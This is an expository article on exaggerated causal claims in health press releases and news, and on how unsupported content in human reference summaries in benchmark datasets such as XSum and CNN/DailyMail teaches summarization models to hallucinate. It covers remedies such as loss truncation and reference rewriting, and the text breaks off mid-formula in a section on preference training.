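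Press releases from journals also contain exaggeration, but much less often than those from British universities. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*, and found exaggerated advice in 23% and exaggerated causal claims in 21% of the relevant releases. Authors usually have less say in a journal's release than in a university's, so the lower rates count against the idea that scientists restrain overeager press officers. Competition may matter more, since reporters routinely check the few elite journals, while universities have to fight for attention.

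Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), in *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), compared 129 press releases from Dutch universities and medical centers with 185 news stories. Of the 106 releases that stated a relationship between two things, 21 (20%) exaggerated it. News stories exaggerated in 34 of 37 cases (92%) when the release did, compared with 6 of 105 (6%) when it did not. One study had found that people in creative occupations were less likely to have Parkinson's disease, but both the press release and the news stories presented creative work as protection against it. Schat and colleagues found no cases of animal research being exaggerated into claims about humans. They often saw journalists copy a release word for word, which makes it more plausible that releases influence the news.

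Journalists also make errors that this scale was not designed to measure. Schat and colleagues mention a study showing that screening lowers the risk of dying from breast cancer, but a newspaper reported that screening lowers the risk of getting it. The newspaper's claim is no more causal than the study's, but it is about a different outcome, so it is an intrinsic error.

### Does exaggeration win coverage?

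Press officers have a reason to exaggerate if it gets their research into the news. Exaggeration seemed to help in the Netherlands, where 71% of the releases with exaggerated claims led to at least one story, against 49% of those without. None of the British studies found that exaggeration significantly increased coverage. In the journal sample, 34% of the releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one story, against 53% of the others.

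For causal claims, though, exaggerated releases got more coverage in two of the British samples, as they did in the Dutch one. Journalists covered 57% of exaggerated university releases in 2011 and 50% of the others, and for journals the figures were 66% and 49%. Across the three samples, they covered 72 of 116 exaggerated releases (62%) and 166 of 336 others (49%). Pooling the studies this way is crude, and Bratton and colleagues found practically no gap (57% against 56%). Exciting findings might also attract both exaggeration and journalists. But it seems too early to tell press officers that exaggeration gains them nothing.

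Much of the exaggeration probably isn't deliberate. A press officer who wants a short, direct sentence will be tempted to replace "is associated with an increase in" with "boosts". Hedges take up space, so anyone who shortens a text has a reason to cut them.

### What happened when researchers edited the releases

In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether press releases influence the news. Nine British press offices sent them health-related releases just before publication, and the team randomly assigned 312 of these to four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, cautious for observational studies ("may increase") and direct for experiments ("increases"). For the second, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received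 both suggestions, and the control group received only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could refuse any suggestion. The team then collected 2,257 news items, which were rated by coders who didn't know which group each release belonged to.

The randomized comparison found small effects:

| News content | With the suggestion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% |
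| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% |
| Included a statement about causality | 15% | 10% |

Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. The groups had ended up with very similar releases, which weakened the comparison. Many press offices had already started writing cautiously, and they rejected some of the suggestions. Among releases about observational studies, the main claim matched the evidence in 91% of releases in the groups with suggested wording and 82% in the other groups.

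Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final content, regardless of group. The main claim in news stories matched the evidence 67% of the time when the release's main claim did, and 39% when it didn't. Like the earlier studies, this comparison is correlational and has the same weaknesses.

The two results are compatible. Suppose the wording of the release does raise the chance of an accurate main claim in the news from 39% to 67%, a gain of 28 points. If the groups' releases differed by only 9 points, the news should differ by about 0.09 × 28, or 2.5 points. The trial found a difference of 2 points, which is about what a strong influence would produce but is small enough that it could also be chance. The trial therefore neither confirms nor undermines the view that journalists take their exaggerations from press releases.

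### Dropped caveats

A caveat is a stated limit of the research, for example that an observational study can't prove that sugary drinks raise blood pressure. Leaving one out can mislead readers.

Sumner and colleagues (2016) combined their university and journal samples to study caveats, because so few releases had any. Only 14% of releases about correlational research included a caveat about cause and effect, and 15% of releases with explicit advice qualified it. Releases that exaggerated were no more likely than others to include a caveat. These percentages cover releases whether or not the journal article contained a caveat, so they don't show exactly how many caveats press offices removed.

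When a release contained a caveat about causality, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't. For caveats about advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%. So even when the press office supplied a caveat, journalists left it out more than half the time. Yet news stories overall were slightly more likely than releases to include a caveat about causality (18% against 14%). Most of the stories that lacked one were based on releases that also lacked one.

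Adams and colleagues looked for more explicit statements about whether a study could show cause and effect. These appeared in 20% of news items when the press release included one, and in under 1% when it didn't. That difference is hard to explain unless journalists took the statements from the releases.

Utrecht University's *How universities themselves contribute to the spread of misinformation* describes how Vonk saw the same thing in research on plastic in the ocean. She studied dozens of press releases, mainly from British and American universities, and more than a hundred news articles. In one release, Australian researchers described a mealworm that could eat plastic and suggested that it might help clean up the oceans, but only after much more research. Journalists copied the hopeful parts and omitted the condition, which gave the impression that someone had solved the problem.

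### Larger samples

Coding thousands of press releases by hand is too slow, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, trained language models to do part of the work. They matched 16,431 pairs of observational studies and press releases from 2008 to 2020, mostly using the releases' links to the original papers. The models classified the main claims as correlational, conditionally causal, directly causal or none of these. A release counted as exaggerated if it made a direct causal claim while the conclusion of the paper's abstract used only correlational language.

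Of the 6,244 releases about papers with correlational conclusions, 1,391 (22%) were exaggerated. The rate was 25% for university releases and 17% for journal releases, and it declined slightly after 2010. This rule is stricter than the seven-point scale because it doesn't count a move from "may increase" to "increases" as exaggeration. But the models saw only the conclusion of the abstract, so a release that accurately repeated a causal claim from elsewhere in the paper would count as exaggerated.

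The measured rate of exaggeration depends heavily on the scale used to grade the strength of claims. The Cardiff group later found that readers don't consistently treat "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase" as different in strength. When the group merged those levels, the rate for university releases in 2011 fell from 33% to 19%, and Yu and colleagues report that the rate for journals fell from 21% to 13%.

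| Study | Releases compared | Causal claims exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, universities, 2011 | 182 | 33% (19% with merged levels) |
| Sumner and colleagues, journals, 2011 | 164 | 21% (13% with merged levels) |
| Bratton and colleagues, universities, 2014–2015 | 154 | 27% |
| Schat and colleagues, Dutch institutions, 2015 | 106 | 20% |
| Yu and colleagues, international, 2008–2020 | 6,244 | 22% |

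About one in five press releases on correlational research probably makes a clearly stronger causal claim than the paper it describes. The rate can vary widely over time, even at the same institutions. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found a rate of 28% in the first half of 2014 and 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the original study had attracted wide attention. Press officers may have become more careful in response to the criticism, but the comparison included only 98 releases, so chance could explain much of the fall.

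Newer samples of press releases may no longer represent human writing. AI probably wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024, according to Cell Press' *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*. The share may differ for universities, but anyone who wants a human baseline from recent releases now has to check whether a person wrote them.

### When the paper is exaggerated too

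Journal articles are usually more cautious than the press releases and news stories about them. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* found that, in every category, papers contained less speculation and fewer promises than press releases or news articles. But a paper can overstate its own evidence, and if a press officer repeats the overstatement, comparing the press release only with the paper won't catch it.

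Bratton and colleagues (2020) estimated that 40% of the 168 correlational articles in their sample already made causal claims, and excluded those articles before measuring exaggeration in the press releases. Suppose the press offices repeated those claims and added a causal claim to a fifth of the remaining releases. Then 52% of all the releases would make a causal claim about correlational research, but only 12% would count as exaggerated, because the other 40% would be faithful summaries of overstated papers.

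The problem extends well beyond medicine. Isch, Dörr and colleagues used language models to classify 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which are collected at a single point in time. On average, 46% of the articles from 1980 to 2024 used causal language in the title or abstract, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). The annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. In an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often took abstracts with causal language as evidence of cause and effect, though less often when the abstract named the study design or described the findings as associations. Five language models sometimes added causal claims when they summarized some of the articles.

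Journalists can also inherit spin from a paper's abstract. Sumner and colleagues (2014) cite a study of 41 news stories about randomized trials, in which only four contained spin that was absent from the paper's abstract.

The baseline can also make a release look worse than it is, especially when the writer adds advice. Researchers writing for other researchers have little reason to advise the public, but newspaper readers may reasonably want advice. Bratton and colleagues (2019) give the example of a study that links chocolate to a lower risk of disease. A press officer might add that people still shouldn't eat too much chocolate. If the article contains no such advice, the coders have to record an exaggeration, even though the advice makes readers less likely to overreact to the finding. They would have to code "Eat more chocolate" the same way. Checking the advice against other sources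 could separate the two, since there is plenty of evidence against eating too much chocolate, but the coders compared it only with the article.

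## How accurate are the human summaries in benchmark datasets?

Unlike abstracts and press releases, many of the human summaries that developers use to train and test models weren't written for readers who wanted a summary. A model needs tens of thousands of examples, and paying people to write them is expensive, so developers have mostly gathered text from the web that looked enough like a summary and paired it with the text beside it. When researchers checked these reference summaries against their sources, they found unsupported information in a fifth to three quarters of them. Most of those figures mainly measure how the developers built the pairs, not how often people make errors when they summarize.

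### Where the summaries came from

XSum, short for "extreme summarization", contains 226,711 BBC news articles that each opened with a sentence introducing the story. The developers removed that sentence, labeled it the summary, and kept the rest as the source. A model therefore can't do well by copying the article's best sentence. But the journalist wrote the rest to follow the opening, not to stand alone. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (2022) describes the task as closer to writing headlines than to summarizing, and notes that some articles are in Welsh.

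CNN/DailyMail began as a fill-in-the-blank reading test, and others adapted it for summarization. Its summaries are the bullet-point highlights that appear with each article, joined into a paragraph. Gigaword uses a news story's headline as the summary of its first sentence. XL-Sum uses the bold introductions from about a million BBC articles in 44 languages, and datasets of scientific papers use the abstracts. WikiBio, which tests whether models can turn tables into text, pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography (the panel of facts at the side) with the biography's opening sentence.

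None of the people who wrote these summaries set out to restate the paired text and add nothing. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) point out that a BBC journalist writes an article's introduction to interest people in the rest of the article rather than to summarize it.

### What annotators found in XSum

Maynez and colleagues picked 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by long-obsolete neural networks. Three annotators, who had trained for the task in two pilot studies, compared every summary with its article. They marked each stretch of words that the article didn't support and labeled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

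| Writer | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic addition | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| PTGen, a recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S, a Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, a Transformer pretrained on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

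In the last column, BBC journalists were about as unreliable as the neural networks of 2020 and slightly worse than the best of them, but their mix of errors was different. Journalists wrote fewer than half as many summaries with intrinsic errors as any model did, a gap too large to be chance. They made extrinsic additions more often than every model, and the difference was significant in two of the four comparisons.

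On average, each annotator marked between eight and nine words of a journalist's XSum summary as extrinsic, meaning the article didn't support them. XSum summaries average 21 words.

Requiring all three annotators to agree lowers these rates. At least one annotator marked something in 1,869 of the 2,000 model summaries (93%), compared with about 77% under the unanimous rule. A looser rule would presumably have raised the journalists' rate too.

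### The year 2016

A good summary can fail this test. The journalist's summary of Zac Goldsmith's nomination for mayor of London includes "2016", which is correct but unsupported because the article doesn't give the year. The article does say that the mayor at the time, Boris Johnson, would step down "next year".

Anyone who read the article on the BBC's website in 2015 knew which year it referred to, if only from the date on the page. XSum keeps the article's text but not its date, so the dataset's readers can't infer the year. The journalist made no mistake and used almost no outside knowledge.

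A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, also wrote "2016" in its summary of this article. It had no date to work from either, so it must have relied on patterns in its training text. In the same sentence, it misnamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was trying to become Labour's candidate. A check against the source alone gives the journalist's "2016" and the model's the same mark, although the journalist was covering the election and the model got the candidate's name and party wrong.

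### The missing truth check

Additions can be true, so Maynez and colleagues also had annotators search Wikipedia and Google for evidence on the model summaries with marked words. Even when true additions counted as acceptable, only 25% to 35% of each model's summaries passed.

Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' summaries out of this check because they were "presumably factual". That is a sensible assumption, since the journalists had reported the stories and their additions were mostly names, dates and places, but the study did not test it and so has no figure for how often the journalists were wrong. The share of their summaries that were faithful or true could be anything from 23%, if every unfaithful summary contained a falsehood, to 100%, if none did. About 4% of all the summaries would be false if one in twenty of the unfaithful ones contained a falsehood, and about 15% if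 one in five did.

The 7.4% rate for intrinsic errors can't be used as a count of mistakes, because it can include true phrases such as "President Obama" and nobody recorded how many of these there were.

### Other datasets

In *XL-Sum*, Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) asked the same questions about roughly 250 article-summary pairs from each of three news datasets. Two annotators read each pair and judged whether the summary contradicted the article, and whether it contained anything a reader couldn't infer from the article. A "yes" from either annotator was enough to count the problem. In *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021) examined 200 pairs from each of three datasets, and also counted summaries that were cut off or unrelated to the source.

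| Dataset | What serves as the summary | Hasan and colleagues | Tejaswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Opening sentence | 72% | 55% |
| Gigaword | Headline | – | 45% |
| XL-Sum (English) | Bold introduction | 37% | – |
| CNN/DailyMail | Highlights | 25% | 18% |

With Maynez and colleagues' 77%, there are three rates for XSum, and they differ by more than 20 points, partly because of the rules and partly because of the judges. Tejaswin and two colleagues had to settle many cases by discussion because the two people labeling each pair initially agreed only about 70% of the time.

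The ranking of the datasets is more stable than the rates themselves. Journalists wrote the summaries in both XSum and CNN/DailyMail, but additions are about three times as common in XSum. Carelessness by BBC journalists is unlikely to explain a gap that large. CNN/DailyMail pairs each summary with a complete article, while each XSum article is missing the sentence that gave the main facts. CNN/DailyMail summaries also tend to stay closer to the article's wording.

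Even CNN/DailyMail is a poor source of examples that are supposed to be faithful. According to Zhang and colleagues, HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognize hallucinations, treats the dataset's references as faithful. If Hasan and colleagues' rate applies to those references, about a quarter of them would fail a strict source-only check.

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in WikiBio, where 62% of the reference sentences contained information that a reader couldn't infer from the infobox. One reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but his infobox lists his dates, birthplace and instrument, not the band. Three crowd workers judged each sentence, and the 62% is based on their majority votes. They often disagreed about what a reader could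 reasonably infer (kappa was 0.30).

Dhingra and colleagues also asked workers to choose between pairs of sentences, and told them to treat extra information as a fault even if it was true and valuable. The human references ranked below the best neural model's sentences. Wikipedia's editors, who wrote the references, didn't know about the rule against extra information, and following it would have made the encyclopedia worse.

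### Faults in the pairing

Some reference summaries have flaws unrelated to the writer. Kryściński and colleagues searched CNN/DailyMail for links to other stories, leftover web code, placeholder text and similar debris, and found it in 0.5% of the training examples, 5.9% of the validation examples and 4.2% of the test examples. One summary of a soccer story ends with an instruction to click on an article about a Christmas party. The rate in Newsroom, a collection from 38 news outlets, was about 3%. These searches used simple text patterns, so they can't detect false claims.

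Manual checks turn up stranger cases. In Gigaword, Tejaswin and colleagues found that the reference summary for a report on the United States beating Uruguay at rugby was "London testing, please ignore." Another reference includes the reporter's byline, which counts as a missing entity because her name isn't in the source sentence. In GovReport, a collection of US government reports, Zhang and colleagues found summary sentences such as "This report will be updated as events warrant." Datasets of scientific papers may be at least as messy. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) examined 743 reference abstracts from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, and reported more noise than in XSum.

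A subtler fault is that some summaries include names missing from the source. BBC journalists give a person's full name and title at the first mention, often in the introduction, and only the surname afterward, so removing the introduction often removes the full name from the source. One XL-Sum summary contains "President-elect Joe Biden", but "Joe" doesn't appear in the article. Across the languages that Hasan and colleagues checked, more than three quarters of the summaries with extra information added details such as first names, job titles or the full form of an acronym. If that holds for English, only about one summary in ten adds anything else.

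Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, put the opening sentence, which XSum uses as the reference summary, back into each article before judging whether model summaries were accurate. If Maynez and colleagues had done the same, every journalist's summary would have appeared word for word in its source, and the failure rate for the same summaries would have fallen from 77% to zero.

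Cutting the source at the other end has a similar effect. In Multi-News, professional editors summarize groups of articles about the same event. Dreyer and colleagues shortened each group to 800 or 500 words because models could read only a limited amount of text. The editors' summaries shared less wording with the 500-word version than with the 800-word version, because they drew on passages that had been cut.

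Medical datasets have the same weakness. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts checked 100 doctor-written summaries against only the section of the hospital record that describes the patient's stay. They found 286 unsupported items, compared with 114 in 100 model-written summaries. But the doctors could consult the whole record, while the models saw only that section. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) found that references were better supported when the dataset included more of a patient's notes, as one would expect if much of the missing support is in notes that the dataset lacks.

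### Background knowledge and real mistakes

Writers add information that was never in the article. Hasan and colleagues attribute much of it to the journalists' general knowledge and understanding of the topic. Such additions are often hard to distinguish from faults in how a dataset pairs sources with summaries. For example, the first name in "Joe Biden" looks like outside knowledge only because of where the developers cut the article. The band Silkworm is a clearer case of outside knowledge, since the infobox never mentioned it.

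Gilhuly and Shahzad's results suggest that the accuracy of human summaries depends heavily on the writer's task. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to split summaries into single facts and check each one against the article. The model classified 69% of the facts in XL-Sum's references as supported, compared with 85% to 90% for seven summarization programs. For a separate set of high-quality human news summaries, the figure was 86%, about the same as for the programs. The low score therefore seems specific to BBC introductions rather than typical of human writing.

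GPT-3.5 was a flawed judge, though. One of the seven programs only copied whole sentences from the article, so everything in its summaries was supported by definition. GPT-3.5 gave it a score of 88%, which means it misjudged about one in eight of that program's facts.

Automatic judges may be less accurate in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) used a program to check whether each article in the XL-Sum training data supported its summary. In English, the program accepted 60% of the summaries, close to Hasan and colleagues' finding that about 63% had no extra information. In Arabic, it accepted only 45%, while human annotators had found nothing extra in about 75%. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that some of the low rates may be due to the program's errors.

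There is much less evidence that the writers made real mistakes. In Hasan and colleagues' samples, about three of the CNN/DailyMail summaries (1.2%) contradicted the article, and none of the XSum or English XL-Sum summaries did. However, samples this small could easily contain no contradictions even if the true rate were 1%.

Even so, summaries that rarely contradict their articles may still contain many mistakes. The same person usually wrote both, so the two may share a mistake, as papers and their abstracts often share spin. A summary may also add a false claim that the article doesn't contradict. Hasan and colleagues' questions weren't designed to detect inflated claims.

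### Writers with strict rules

*GUMSum* (2023) contains summaries by people who knew they were supposed to stick to the source. The summaries cover 213 English documents in 12 genres, from news and fiction to conversations and video blogs. About 20 people, mostly students in a computational linguistics course, wrote them. Each summary had to be a single sentence that could replace reading the document, and writers had to leave out anything the document didn't mention, even if they were fairly sure it was true. They also had to keep the document's own words instead of using synonyms. A teaching assistant and the instructor then checked every summary.

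The writers took the rules seriously. One document is an online discussion that is almost certainly about the film *Batman v Superman*, but nobody in it gives the full title, so the summary refers to "Snyder's movie about Batman and Superman". A BBC journalist would have named the film, and XSum's annotators would have marked the title as an extrinsic addition.

Twelve linguistics students then evaluated human and model summaries of 24 of the documents, and wrote a second summary of each. Violations in the human summaries were "rare and subtle". One evaluator objected to calling a video blogger "she" because the blogger hadn't stated her pronouns. Another complained that "Washington" was ambiguous without "DC". The models' errors were much cruder. One summary, for example, presented a short story as a BBC documentary.

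People still made real mistakes under these rules. One of the second human summaries of a news story about the space shuttles' retirement treated *Discovery* as about to retire, although it had already retired. This is an ordinary intrinsic error that neither the pairing nor outside knowledge can explain. One of the models made a similar error.

### Which figures can serve as a human error rate?

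The rates of unsupported information in XSum, XL-Sum, Gigaword and WikiBio don't measure human error, because the writers weren't working from the text that the judges checked their summaries against. The rates are useful only for predicting how often a strict judge that checks only the source will reject the references. For the same reason, the 76.9% rate for journalists can't be compared with the 73.1% rate for the best model, because the model summarized an article without its opening, while the journalist had the whole story.

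The 18% to 25% figure for CNN/DailyMail is closer to a fair measure, since the articles are complete. It could serve as a rough upper limit on how often highlight writers make claims that aren't in the article. It isn't a measure of how often they are wrong, because nobody had told them to avoid adding true information. Kryściński and colleagues' 4.2% is an error rate for web scraping.

Counting contradictions comes closest to counting the writers' own mistakes. The contradiction rate of zero to 1.2% is therefore useful as a minimum, but comparing it with a model's total rate of unsupported claims would make people look far better than they are. A fair comparison would count only the model's contradictions.

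GUMSum's writers worked under nearly the right conditions, with one source and a clear rule. But its published summaries are the work of a writer and two checkers, so comparing them with a model's first draft would favor the humans. The evaluation also gives no overall error rate for people, and 24 documents would be too few to estimate one precisely. Even if the evaluators had found no errors, the true rate could have been as high as 12%.

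## What do models learn from inaccurate human summaries?

For years, developers trained summarizers to imitate reference summaries. A model trained this way also learns to make unsupported claims when the references contain them, because the standard method rewards it for matching the reference whether or not the source supports the words.

### Why training rewards unsupported words

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). At each step it gives every possible next word a probability. In supervised training, developers show the model a source and its reference summary, then adjust the model to reduce this sum, known as the log loss:

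−Σ log p(next word | source, words so far)

The loss is a sum over the words of the reference summary. The lower the probability the model assigns to a word, the more that word adds to the loss, whether or not the source supports it.

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives an example from Gigaword, where the references are headlines. The source sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling its first new system for personal computers in five years. The headline ends with "Available to Businesses Thursday", but the source doesn't mention Thursday.

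To simplify, suppose a model has written "Microsoft unveils new software" and gives the next word a 0.9 probability of being "for" (as in "for personal computers") and a 0.1 probability of being "Thursday". If the reference continues with "for", the loss on that word is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If it continues with "Thursday", the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, and training will make "Thursday" more likely after similar sources.

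Now suppose that 35 of every 100 similar headlines name a day and 65 don't. If the model names a day with probability p, its average loss on that word is

−0.35 ln p − 0.65 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.65, when p is 0.35. A model that almost never named a day (p = 0.01) would have a loss of 1.62. A model therefore minimizes its loss by naming an unsupported day about a third of the time.

When a journalist's summary correctly names a weekday that the article doesn't mention, a model trained on it can learn to add weekdays without having the information to choose the right one. If the five weekdays are equally likely, four out of five of these additions will be false. This may be part of the reason that over 90% of the models' extrinsic additions in Maynez and colleagues' study were wrong.

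The damage also depends on how the model chooses words. A model that always takes the most probable word would never name a day here, because each weekday has a probability of 0.07, while one that samples words in proportion to their probabilities would name a day in a third of its headlines. Kang and Hashimoto asked crowd workers to rate how much of the information in each headline was in the article. Headlines from random sampling scored 2.96 on average, those from beam search (which looks for high-probability sentences) scored 3.51, and the journalists' own scored 3.63.

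They also checked 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% included facts missing from the source. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the rest. By those figures, the unsupported headlines account for nearly half of the total loss, so a large part of training teaches the model to add unsupported facts.

### How much of the error comes from the data?

The most direct comparison comes from research on dialogue rather than summarization. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) studied three collections of conversations in which people had a passage of facts to draw on. Two linguists judged 200 human replies from each collection, then 200 replies from each of three models trained on it. They counted a reply as hallucinated if the passage didn't fully support it, even if it was true.

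| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL (GPT-2 with added signals that steer it toward supported text) | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

The human rates are weak evidence about summaries because more than half of the people's hallucinations were opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which are normal in a chat. The gap between people and the models that imitated them is more relevant, and for GPT-2 it was 15 to 19 points.

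Dziri and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on perfect replies would still hallucinate, so we can't attribute 62 points of GPT-2's 81% hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia to the data and the other 19 to the model. The data alone doesn't determine the rate either, since CTRL learned from the same conversations and its rate was 36%. But CTRL's replies were less relevant. The linguists classed 42% of them as uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of people's, mostly because CTRL copied chunks of the passage that didn't fit the conversation.

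One possible reason models amplify the problem is that they always continue from words a person wrote during training, but from their own words in use, so one mistake can lead to another.

Summarization shows a similar mix. On XSum, the neural networks wrote unfaithful summaries about as often as the journalists did, but made intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the source article, more than twice as often. The networks could have learned from the reference summaries to add facts, but most of their intrinsic errors must have had another cause. Changing the training summaries while keeping the model the same is a better test of the data's role, and several proposed remedies do this.

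### Dropping bad examples

Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, loss truncation, uses the model's loss to filter out headlines that are probably unsupported, so no one has to check the references. Unsupported headlines tend to have a high loss, and more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed facts that weren't in the source. The model first trains on every example, because early losses are uninformative and it can learn grammar even from a bad headline. After that, training skips any example whose loss is above a cutoff.

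On Gigaword, the cutoff excluded 60% of the examples. Only about 35% of the headlines were unsupported, so at least two in five of the excluded ones must have been supported.

To get the most reliable headlines, they also had the model write many candidates and picked one from the tenth with the lowest loss. These headlines scored 3.79 for accuracy, higher than the journalists' 3.63. The journalists are a weak baseline, though, because a third of their headlines contained facts from outside the source. The model's headlines also became much less varied, scoring 0.12 for diversity, compared with 0.98 for ordinary sampling. Loss truncation alone scored 0.88 for diversity, but the crowd workers didn't rate its accuracy, so much of the accuracy gain may come from picking low-loss candidates.

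A newer approach is to score the reference summaries first and train only on the best. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) started with 100,000 biomedical papers and used the program AlignScore to measure how well each paper supported its abstract. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the 5,000 best-supported abstracts and compared it with versions trained on 5,000 random abstracts and on all 100,000. Automatic judges scored each version's summaries of 500 other papers.

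| Training abstracts | AlignScore | FineSurE | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at random | 0.825 | 0.913 | 0.843 |
| 5,000 with the highest AlignScore | 0.883 | 0.957 | 0.849 |
| All 100,000 | 0.828 | 0.935 | 0.874 |

The AlignScore result was bound to improve because AlignScore was used to select the examples, but the score from FineSurE, which checks faithfulness sentence by sentence, also improved. The G-Eval score, which averages factual consistency, coherence and relevance, was higher with all the data, so discarding 95% of the abstracts evidently made the summaries worse in some way. The scores don't show whether the summaries lost coverage, and no person checked them.

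Selection of this kind also can't remove spin that an abstract inherits from its paper, because such an abstract will look well supported.

### Rewriting the references

Dropping examples only works if enough good ones remain. According to *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, an earlier filter for unsupported names kept 99% of CNN/DailyMail and 66% of XSum. But in the study's own set of hospital-stay summaries, 59% of the reference sentences failed an automatic test of support, so the researchers rewrote those sentences rather than dropping them.

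The researchers had no corrected sentences to learn from, so they had a model corrupt 417,318 supported sentences, for example by swapping in a related drug or diagnosis. A second model learned to restore each original from the corrupted version and the relevant notes. The researchers then ran this second model on the 595,300 unsupported sentences and trained new summarizers on the results.

| Training references | Unsupported medical terms | Sentences judged supported | Coverage |
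|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Original, with loss truncation | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Poorly supported references dropped | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten, close to the notes' wording | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten in freer wording | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Coverage is the share of the reference's supported medical terms that also appear in the model's summary. Loss truncation barely helped, perhaps because the model had already learned to add unsupported terms before the program began skipping examples. Dropping poor references halved the rate of unsupported terms but slightly reduced coverage. Rewriting did far better on both measures. Freer rewrites gave the best coverage but slightly more unsupported terms than closer ones.

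Rewriting the references made the summaries less coherent, probably because the reviser handled each sentence separately. An experienced clinician rated summaries for ten patients on a five-point scale. Training on the freer rewrites instead of the original references raised consistency with the notes from 1.5 to 3.5 but lowered coherence from 3.5 to 2.7. These figures are rough because they come from one rater and ten patients.

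The automatic figures may also be too favorable, because they are based on counting terms, not on checking what the summary says about them. In the paper's example, the doctor's sentence mentioned cough medicines that were missing from the notes. The reviser replaced it with a sentence saying that the patient "was on BiPAP", a form of breathing support, when she arrived on the ward. The notes mention BiPAP, so the term counts as supported, but they also appear to record that staff had taken her off it before the transfer. The reviser replaced an extrinsic addition that was probably true with an intrinsic error.

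Editing by hand is safer but slow. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced 286 unsupported items in 100 summaries written by doctors. Finding and agreeing on those items alone took two annotators 36 hours each. The team then trained Llama 2 on either the original or the cleaned summaries, and prompted GPT-4 with five examples of one kind or the other. Both models are now old. The annotators checked the summaries these models wrote for 20 other patients.

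| Model and examples | Unsupported facts per summary | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

When trained on the doctors' original summaries, Llama 2 added unsupported facts at nearly the doctors' own rate of 2.86 per summary. Removing unsupported facts from the training summaries cut Llama 2's rate by 40% without losing key facts, although its summaries then contained more medical jargon. The number of unsupported facts varied so much between patients that chance could explain some of the improvement. GPT-4 did slightly better with no examples than with the doctors' original summaries as examples, which suggests that imitating the doctors may have made it worse.

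The doctors could see more of the record than the models could, and one invented patient shows why this matters. Llama 2 trained on the original summaries generated an instruction for this patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that wasn't in the source. Hegselmann and colleagues consider this reasonable advice of a kind common in patient summaries. But the model had presumably just learned that these summaries often contain a dose, and had not chosen one for this patient as a doctor would.

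### Training on human preferences

Developers can also train a model on people's choices between summaries, so that it no longer has to imitate a reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with posts from Reddit, whose authors often add a short summary of their own. Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices by minimizing

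−log σ(r(preferred summary) − r(other summary))

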